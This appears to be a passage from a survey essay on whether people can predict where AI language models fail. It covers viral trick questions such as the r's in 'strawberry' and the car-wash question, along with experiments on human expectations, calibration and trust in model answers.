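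Training on one checkable task doesn't always help with others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whatever it trained on, but hardly improved at puzzles unless it trained on puzzles. The two findings conflict on whether training on mathematics helps with puzzles, so even a user who knew exactly what a company had trained a model on would have trouble predicting the side effects.

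Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a more general version, in which a model's strengths and weaknesses depend on where a limited amount of updating accumulates during training. They propose testing whether early patterns of updating predict later unevenness better than the model's size does. If they do, developers might be able to foresee weak areas, but users couldn't use this method because they can't observe training.

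Gaps in the training data are easier for an outsider to judge. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common in writing than the others. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on these three and worse on rarer shifts. Someone who knew which shifts were common could have predicted this pattern. But a lack of examples does not predict a failure that remains after the examples are added. Tsiokos gave networks extra training on boards at the cut-offs, and the misreadings did not reliably go away.

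Another explanation points to tokens, the chunks of text that a language model receives instead of single letters. It predicts that models will miscount the r's in "strawberry", but it doesn't explain why they miscount mugs in a photograph. It is incomplete even for letters. If the word is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model that had learned how many r's each chunk contains could add 1, 0 and 2. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that, in general, such a table of counts is enough for an exact answer.

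*CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurs than on how the word is split into tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same count, typically "1". A user who had noticed this could predict, without knowing anything about tokens, that the models would undercount the r's in "strawberry".

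Weak perception is an obvious possible explanation for the visual errors that dominate the exam by Kelly and colleagues. It would explain the miscounted mugs but not the car-wash advice, which involves no picture. Some visual errors may also come from failing to use visual information rather than failing to perceive it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes to check whether a model's internal state contained the object and the colour, material or shape that a question asked about. They estimate that in 84% of the errors by a LLaVA model and 70% of those by a Qwen model, the evidence was present but the model did not use it successfully.

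*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines cases where six models' answers barely respond to changes in the picture. Probes of the image-processing component could often detect the change, yet the models' preferred answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Tsiokos's results are a reason for caution, since information that a probe can read may be in a form that the rest of the network can't easily use. But if the estimates are roughly right, giving a model a clearer picture will prevent fewer errors than a user might expect.

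The standard explanation, according to *On Jaggedness* (2026), is evolutionary. Human minds evolved to be good at what helped our ancestors, while AI systems have different hardware and learn differently. The essay objects that AI has steadily caught up on several skills that evolution rewarded in people, including recognising faces and producing language. A user who expected AI to fail at every ancient human skill would often be wrong.

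### Task length and the chance of failure

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute uneven competence to a gap in training data that more ordinary text would not fill. Text records what people did, but much less of the self-monitoring and changes of plan behind it. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote working pages but most often filled them with invalid positions, which a chess library already in the program could have detected. Their theory predicts this sort of unchecked mistake, but not miscounted mugs, because the classification they adopt lists visual perception among the abilities that AI has mastered.

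They support the theory with an argument about long tasks. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's t50 is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its t80 is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as Toby Ord proposed in 2025. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then e^(−ht), where h is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.8 and then to 0.5 gives

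t80 / t50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The failure rate cancels out of the ratio of t80 to t50, so a better agent would have a longer t80 and t50 but the same ratio. Mineault and colleagues report a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and 0.04 for people. The table applies these ratios to three workers who all succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

| t80 / t50 | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
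|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant failure rate) | 3.1 hours |
| 0.2 (models since GPT-4) | 5 hours |
| 0.04 (people) | 25 hours |

When the ratio is lower, success declines more slowly as tasks get longer, as if the hourly risk of failure fell during the work. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people have a lower ratio because they notice and correct their mistakes, and that the heavier training introduced with GPT-4 gave models some of this ability. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, t50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed about the same. They take this to mean that newer models make fewer errors per step but are no better at recovering from them.

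A lower ratio of t80 to t50 can be a disadvantage. For a model with a t50 of 16 hours, a ratio of 0.32 gives a t80 of about 5 hours, while a ratio of 0.2 gives just over 3. The human ratio is also uncertain. Mineault and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to two results, a success rate of 50% on tasks of about 90 minutes and 20% on tasks of 16 hours. The curve also implies that people fail one in five tasks that take under four minutes, which is hard to believe.

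Differences between tasks could also produce a low ratio, even if models never recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent fails at a steady rate of once an hour on half of all tasks and once every twenty hours on the other half. Its overall ratio would be 0.21, almost exactly what Mineault and colleagues report for current models. If the ratio is low because models sometimes recover, a user trying to predict failures would have to guess which mistakes a model will recover from. If it is low because some tasks are much riskier than others of the same length, the user could learn to recognise the risky ones.

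## Widely shared trick questions and what happened to them

Many people learn from screenshots where AI systems fail. Someone asks a chatbot an easy question, gets a silly answer and posts it, and others try the same question. Such a post shows that a chatbot can fail this way, but not how often it does.

Four of these questions became especially well known. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (Language Log, 2024) collects early posts about counting the r's in that word. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) discusses the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9 among examples popular in late 2024. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) introduces a problem about a girl's siblings. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces a question about a car wash to a post on the social network Mastodon.

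| Question | Circulating by | Early failures | First reliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 26 August 2024 | ChatGPT, Gemini | uncertain; OpenAI announced success on 28 April 2026 |
| Which is higher, 9.11 or 9.9? | late 2024 | uncertain | uncertain |
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | 2024 | nearly every leading model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | o1-preview |
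| Should I walk or drive to the car wash? | 15 February 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral, Perplexity | five models, by 19 February 2026 |

The questions may be older than these dates, because earlier posts may have gone unnoticed. It is usually harder to tell when a failure ended than when it began, because few people post correct answers.

### Counting letters and comparing decimals

In an August 2024 conversation that Language Log quotes, ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry" and gave the same number after the user spelled the word out. The failure was already inconsistent. One reader commented that ChatGPT had just given the right number, and another that it was right about "raspberry" and "loganberry". A model that answered "two" for every berry would be right about "loganberry" by luck, but wrong about "raspberry", which has three r's.

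On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced that the system could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s…’ test* (2026) reports that when people tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, ChatGPT gave one user the answer "one". In TechRadar's own test, GPT-5.5 was right about "strawberry" but counted only two r's in "cranberry".

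TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for particular words. That is possible, but the readers' comments from 2024 describe similarly uneven results when OpenAI had no reason to single out "raspberry". A model that counts unreliably will be right about some words and wrong about others without any special fix. Testing the model repeatedly on a few dozen ordinary words would give better evidence, because a hard-coded answer would make its results on "strawberry" stand out from those on words of similar length.

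The decimal question has a different problem, because "9.11" is sometimes the right answer. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Sarkar finds this defence of the models brittle, because explaining the context to a model may not correct the answer, while small changes of wording that add no context often do. A user who believed the version-number explanation would therefore have predicted poorly which prompts would work.

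### Alice's brother

In the sibling problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues tested models with four pairs of small numbers, at least 30 times per pair, and most models were right less than 20% of the time, but GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%.

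The averages combine very different results. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. Both versions require the same reasoning, so a user who had seen GPT-4 solve one would have had good reason to expect it to solve the other.

Easier questions about the same family would have misled the user too. Most models could say how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and even how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. These controls make it unlikely that the models misunderstood the family or couldn't add.

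The direction of the error was easier to predict. The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters given in the question, which is one too low because it leaves Alice out. Asking several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the majority was wrong on the bad number pairs. A user couldn't fix the error by adding one to every answer either, because that would make the correct ones wrong.

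OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved the problem almost every time. It also solved a harder version about cousins. Nezhurina et al. then wrote a puzzle about two overlapping circles of colleagues, again with the answer M + 1. On this puzzle, o1-preview's success rate ranged from under 60% to over 80%, depending on the number used.

### The car-wash question

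In a question posted on Mastodon, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The poster tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew 943 comments.

Four days after the post, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a larger test done for the company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were sometimes right.

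In these results, a model's first answer helped predict its later ones. The 11 models that had passed the first time were right on 82 of their next 110 tries (75%), while the 42 that had failed were right on 24 of 420 (6%). Someone who expected every model to repeat its first answer would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who expected "walk" from all of them.

A model's general strength was a worse predictor of whether it would answer correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older budget model, was right ten times out of ten, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. A model could also give the right answer by accident. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the next ten tries it made the same argument but chose "walk".

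The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Wunderlich had expected far more people to get it right. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't distinguish people who would always get it wrong from people who clicked too fast.

Opper sells access to AI models and tools for supplying them with context, and Wunderlich's article recommends better context as a remedy. Other tests support the basic finding. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with a distance of 100 metres, and it never recommended driving, just as it scored zero out of ten in Opper's test. But Jo's results support the remedy less. Telling the model that the user's car was in the driveway raised its score only to 6 out of 20, while requiring it to write down the situation and the task before choosing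 an action raised the score to 17.

In all 17 of those successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it had described the task in terms of the person. A reader who saw only that description could have predicted every answer. But Jo noticed the pattern afterwards, and 20 answers from one model are a small sample.

### How much the distance counts

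Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a study first posted in March, measured how strongly models lean towards each answer. They gave the question to six models that anyone can download, added the word "Final:" and calculated the probability that the next word would be "walk" or "drive". Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive". The six models scored from 2.2, where "walk" is nine times as likely, to 13.8, where it is about a million times as likely.

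To find out which part of the question was responsible, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal and measured how much the score changed. They used three kinds of replacement. The last column below shows the change from replacing the distance divided by the change from replacing the goal.

| Replacement | Distance becomes | Goal becomes | Ratio across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
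| Blank | ____ | ____ | 1.3 to 37 |
| Vaguer phrase | "not far from my home" | "take care of something" | 1.2 to 19 |
| Opposite implication | "100km away from my home" | "buy a coffee" | 8.7 to 38 |

The study's best-known figure, that distance has 8.7 to 38 times the influence of the goal, comes from the last row, which compares an extreme change of distance with a modest change of errand. The ratios in the other rows vary so much that a later version of the study treats them only as a ranking. Distance still has more influence than the goal for all six models under every replacement.

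Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. Whether it makes sense to walk to a coffee shop depends on the distance, but washing a car requires taking it there, so a model that took this into account would favour driving at every step. Instead, all six models favoured walking at short distances and gradually moved towards driving as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop. The correlation between the car wash and coffee shop curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

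The goal did have some effect. Qwen3-8B switched to driving at 200 metres for the car wash and at 1 kilometre for coffee. The unstated requirement lowered the switching distance, but distance still decided the answer. These results show how the answers depend on the wording, not what happens inside the models. The models also had no chance to write out any reasoning before answering.

A seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings of the question, but its preference followed the distance almost as closely as the other models' did. It gave the right answer because it had a stronger overall preference for driving, which is a poor reason to trust it on other questions of this type. In Opper's test it was right only once in ten tries, so the method of asking also matters.

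### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who say a failure is fixed may mean that the model now answers the exact question correctly, that it also answers close variants correctly, or that it no longer makes that kind of mistake. For example, a model might count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still miscount them in "cranberry".

Even a claim about the exact question can be hard to settle. OpenAI's announcement of 28 April also covered the car wash question, but when TechRadar's writer tried it, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car had to come along. Different settings may explain the discrepancy. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 89 answers to a similar question, collected between March and May, of which 34 were wrong. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed when they answered at once but passed with "thinking"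 switched on, which had them reason at length first. GPT-5.4 failed in both modes.

Horrocks also found that DeepSeek R1 answered incorrectly in April and correctly in May, and that Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. Under the rules in *The Carwash Test*, each result is a single answer in a new chat. Opper's repeated runs show how often the same model can change its answer, so either difference could be due to chance.

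One close variant is the same question in a different setting. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the short instructions that had helped its predecessor. Jo then put those instructions inside the much longer instructions of a real interview-coaching product. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. The product's instructions included "lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made the model answer before reasoning. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

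The best evidence on this class of failure is a set of 100 everyday questions that Li and colleagues put to ten models in July 2026. Each question has an unstated requirement, which the models met 94% of the time on average. They did worst, at 73%, on questions that require bringing an object along, as the original trick question does. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right.

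Li and colleagues paired each question with a near-identical one in which the requirement no longer applies. (In an earlier set of questions, the errand became picking up a gift card from the car wash, which can be done on foot.) Average accuracy on the altered questions fell to 78%, as models acted on requirements that weren't there. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 18% of the time.

An overall score can therefore make a remedy look better than it is. On the earlier set, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its overall score from 51% to 58%. The whole gain came from questions without the requirement, while accuracy fell from 67% to 57% on the questions that had it, which the instruction was meant to help with. None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the newest models have the same weaknesses.

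### What a famous failure is evidence of

Sarkar argues that people who ask a model how many r's are in "strawberry" already know the answer and want a wrong one they can share. If so, people can tell almost nothing about how often a model fails from the number of screenshots of wrong answers. Sarkar concludes that researchers should not use such answers to motivate their work. That seems too strong, since the car-wash failure turned out to be repeatable and led Li and colleagues to a weakness that several models share.

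Researchers sometimes deliberately select questions that models fail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests, each with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by numbers that invite a calculation. Wu and colleagues tested drafts on a strong model, reworded those it handled correctly, and kept only versions it failed. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. Li and colleagues instead chose their 100 questions by human ratings, and the average score was 94%. The tasks also differ, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

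More than a quarter of the 10,000 people surveyed also chose to walk, which weakens the common claim that these failures prove models lack something every human has. Some official answers are debatable too. Li and colleagues count "drive" as correct for someone with a flat tyre 80 metres from a tyre shop, but a mechanic might advise against driving on a flat.

A model may stop failing a trick question because the question has become well known. In TechRadar's test, Grok's answer mentioned that the car-wash question had become a popular test. On Opper's website, one model's answer cited the models that had passed as support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Nezhurina and colleagues had published their first set of problems, so they suspect it did well on some of their problems because its developers had trained it on similar ones.

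Publicity can't explain every success. Five models answered correctly ten times out of ten within four days of the Mastodon post, almost certainly too soon for anyone to have trained them on it. Publicity doesn't guarantee a fix either. GPT-5.5 was still failing in late April, although the researcher Marina Danilevsky said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* that the example would no longer work because "It's been learned". GPT-5.5 also chose "walk" in an undated vote on Opper's site, where Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive".

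None of these accounts describes anyone predicting the original failure before trying the question. The Mastodon post reported answers its author had already seen, and Nezhurina and colleagues call their result surprising. People can find a failure by trying questions without having predicted it, as in Google's contest for new exam questions.

Once a failure is known, people can predict related ones, but it is hard to know how far to generalise. Nezhurina and colleagues changed the siblings to friends and saw the same swings. The strength of the misleading cue also helps predict failures. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios with a strong, medium and weak cue, and average accuracy was 70%, 76% and 84% respectively. But someone who concluded from the car wash question that models generally overlook unstated requirements would have predicted far too many failures. On the 100 questions from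 July, models missed 27% of the requirements to bring an object along and 8% of those about whether a method could do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot. They missed less than 1% of the rest, which included whether a shop was open and whether a business offered a service.

Questions about bringing an object along make up 16% of the set but account for about 69% of the missed requirements, so a reviewer who checked only those would have caught over four times as many missed requirements as one who checked the same number of questions at random. But that reviewer would have been unprepared for the paired questions, where models invented requirements more than three times as often as they had missed real ones.

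## Experiments on people's predictions of model errors

Researchers can test people's predictions directly by asking how likely a model is to get something right and then checking the model's answer. The largest experiments of this kind used models from before 2025, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models' error rates don't describe current systems, but the findings about how people reason may still apply, since people change more slowly than models.

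### Generalising from one answer to another

People who see a model answer one question draw conclusions about what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function, which describes how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after the person sees its answer to another.

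In one study, researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

When Vafa and colleagues paired the two questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. Few people would expect a model's correct answer about a television sitcom to show whether it can add. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and mostly used those pairs in later rounds.

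BERT predicted whether people's beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. This shows that people generalise in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they generalise well. The AUC probably overstates how predictable people are, because the test included only pairs that BERT had already rated as very likely or very unlikely to change a belief. For randomly chosen pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, which matches the pattern in the survey.

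People's conclusions were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps, but failed a problem with almost the same wording. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Benchmark scores don't reflect the fact that users choose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues define a model's human-deployed performance as

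Σ h(x) t(x)

where h(x) is the share of the user's questions to the model that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The choice of questions depends on what the user believes about the model, so a model can answer more questions correctly and still score lower.

They give an example with two models, which is illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A narrow model can do only the arithmetic. A broad model can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. The user soon learns what the narrow model can do, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets all 10 right. After seeing the broad model handle multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all 30 questions and gets 20 right, or 67%.

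The broad model still produced twice as many correct answers. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses c points, the narrow model scores 10 and the broad one 20 − 10c. The user is better off with the narrow model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models in a similar way. If a mistake costs α times what a correct answer is worth, a user should rely on the model only when the chance of success is above α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. For each question, they gave credit of

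yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's belief that the model will succeed and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. They then divided the total by what perfect foresight would have earned.

| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold. At 50%, it benefits from answering more questions correctly. At 99%, correct answers hardly count, and the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that the model would correctly answer the questions it later missed. GPT-4's frequent successes raise people's expectations for those questions too, which Vafa and colleagues describe as false confidence.

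The ranking at 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs. GPT-4 was still first at 90%. The beliefs in this step were BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers from people who had seen these models at work. The results are better evidence that GPT-4's greater ability brought little benefit when mistakes were heavily penalized than that it did harm.

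### Using human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how many people had failed each problem. They then paid 911 people for accurately predicting ChatGPT's results and 222 others for accurately predicting the results of a randomly chosen person.

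Participants predicted less success on problems that people find harder. Their predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, but accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all. Participants also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. These inferences make sense for a person, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably struggle with algebra, but they misled participants about ChatGPT.

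In a larger study, the difficulty of a question for humans was a better guide to how models would perform. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as editing a schedule. They measured each question's difficulty by asking people how likely the average person was to fail it. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that people rated as harder.

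The range of questions may explain the different results. Zhou and colleagues used sums of up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters, while Dreyfuss and Raux took all their problems from school tests. How hard a problem is for humans can help predict model errors when comparing a trivial sum with an enormous one, but it may help little when comparing two ordinary exam questions.

Even in Zhou and colleagues' study, models failed some easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions in any of the five areas. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. In most areas, there was no level of difficulty below which users could trust the answers without checking them. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Models are now much more reliable on easy questions,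 as the best models' results on Kelly and colleagues' exam showed.

People sometimes predict a system well by imagining what they would do in its place. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would, even if a large language model did the ranking. When any of these conditions was not met, their accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that only counted words.

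Imagining one's own answer is much less useful for predicting a model's errors. When most people would answer a question correctly, a model's mistake necessarily differs from the answer they imagine, so the method gives them no warning. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related bias in questions about preferences. Participants' average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

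### Judging an answer after reading it

Judgments made after reading an answer are not predictions in the strict sense, but they determine which answers a user will check or reject.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to label models' outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to answer "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers. These mistakes were rare enough to be safe only on easy additions and some anagrams, which are simple to verify. Models made more errors on harder questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers to them. The later models also evaded fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, which removed an obvious sign of failure.

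*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, which ordinary users don't see. Each of 301 participants in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

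| | AUC of readers' confidence | AUC of model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models held information that could have helped them. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This overestimate depends partly on the questions, which Steyvers and colleagues chose to cover the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so readers who expected a more typical score would have overestimated the models for that reason alone. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on ranking.

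Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave its answer with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers trusted answers less when the phrase expressed uncertainty. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

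However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study of several chatbots, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that as tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. This suggests why long answers are hard to judge.

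### Experts who rate the task

The best evidence that people can anticipate failures comes from specialists. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 tasks. Each task is to predict an experiment's result from a description of its setup. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right without web access. Experts working in their own subfields got about 20% right.

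The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy was about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave.

Models also did better on tasks that experts considered feasible than on those that experts considered difficult, but the models' own ratings did not predict their performance in this way. A laboratory deciding which of a model's predictions to trust would therefore have learned more from an expert's rating of the task than from the model's own rating.

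This result is an exception to the finding that human difficulty misleads people, probably because some experiment descriptions don't contain enough information to determine the result. Nobody can reliably predict the result in those cases, and an expert can recognise this without knowing anything about AI. Nobody asked the experts where GPT-5.2 in particular would fail, so their ratings would not reveal a weakness peculiar to models, such as miscounting objects in a picture. The 80% figure also applies only to tasks that experts gave the top rating. Overall accuracy was about 20%, so these were at most a fifth of the tasks, assuming accuracy was at least 5% at every rating.

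Models' ratings of their own chances are not always useless. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one. It settled 9 of the 87 in the final analysis, or 10%, after giving an average estimate of 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. But its AUC was 0.71, so the estimates had some value for deciding which problems to try first. (With only nine successes, that figure is uncertain.)

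Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who took their stated confidence literally would therefore check too few answers to hard questions and too many to the easiest.

### Reactions to easy and hard mistakes

People may use a system less if a mistake on an easy task makes it seem less predictable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults each watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

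Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules made it best to bid what that chance was worth to them, so someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and didn't mind risk would bid $0.45. Dividing the average bid by the reward gives a rough estimate of how often participants expected the tool to succeed.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
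|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants bid only slightly less after seeing more errors. The success rate they saw fell by 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. The bids may have been low because participants were cautious about losing money or doubted their ability to write the instructions.

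Bids differed little by the difficulty of the failed diagrams, averaging $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger effect. They suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is clear, just as they accept that a calculator can multiply but not talk. They propose testing this with patterns that are harder to notice. The average bids also don't show whether participants learned the pattern. Participants who learned it would have bid less on simple diagrams than on complex ones after seeing the tool fail on simple ones.

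Other experiments did find that people judge AI systems more harshly for mistakes on easy cases. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system for detecting people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more.

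Dreyfuss and Raux also found an effect on behaviour. They showed 905 current or expectant parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some answers were close to the question, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were much further off, such as a recommendation of baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the closer answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the more distant ones. The parents saw only failures, so they had little besides the type of mistake to judge the chatbot by. The diagram participants also saw successes and a summary of the error rate, which may be why the type of mistake mattered less to them.

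### Learning from longer experience

Most of these participants had little time to learn about a system. The typical respondent in Vafa and colleagues' survey finished in 12 minutes and never saw more than one answer before revising an estimate. Regular users see hundreds of answers from the same model and might learn patterns that a short experiment can't reveal.

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a longer test with 60 rounds. In each round, participants gave a mathematics problem to either a person or ChatGPT and learned whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours. People did better than ChatGPT on the blue problems (78% against 66%) and far worse on the green ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to ChatGPT.

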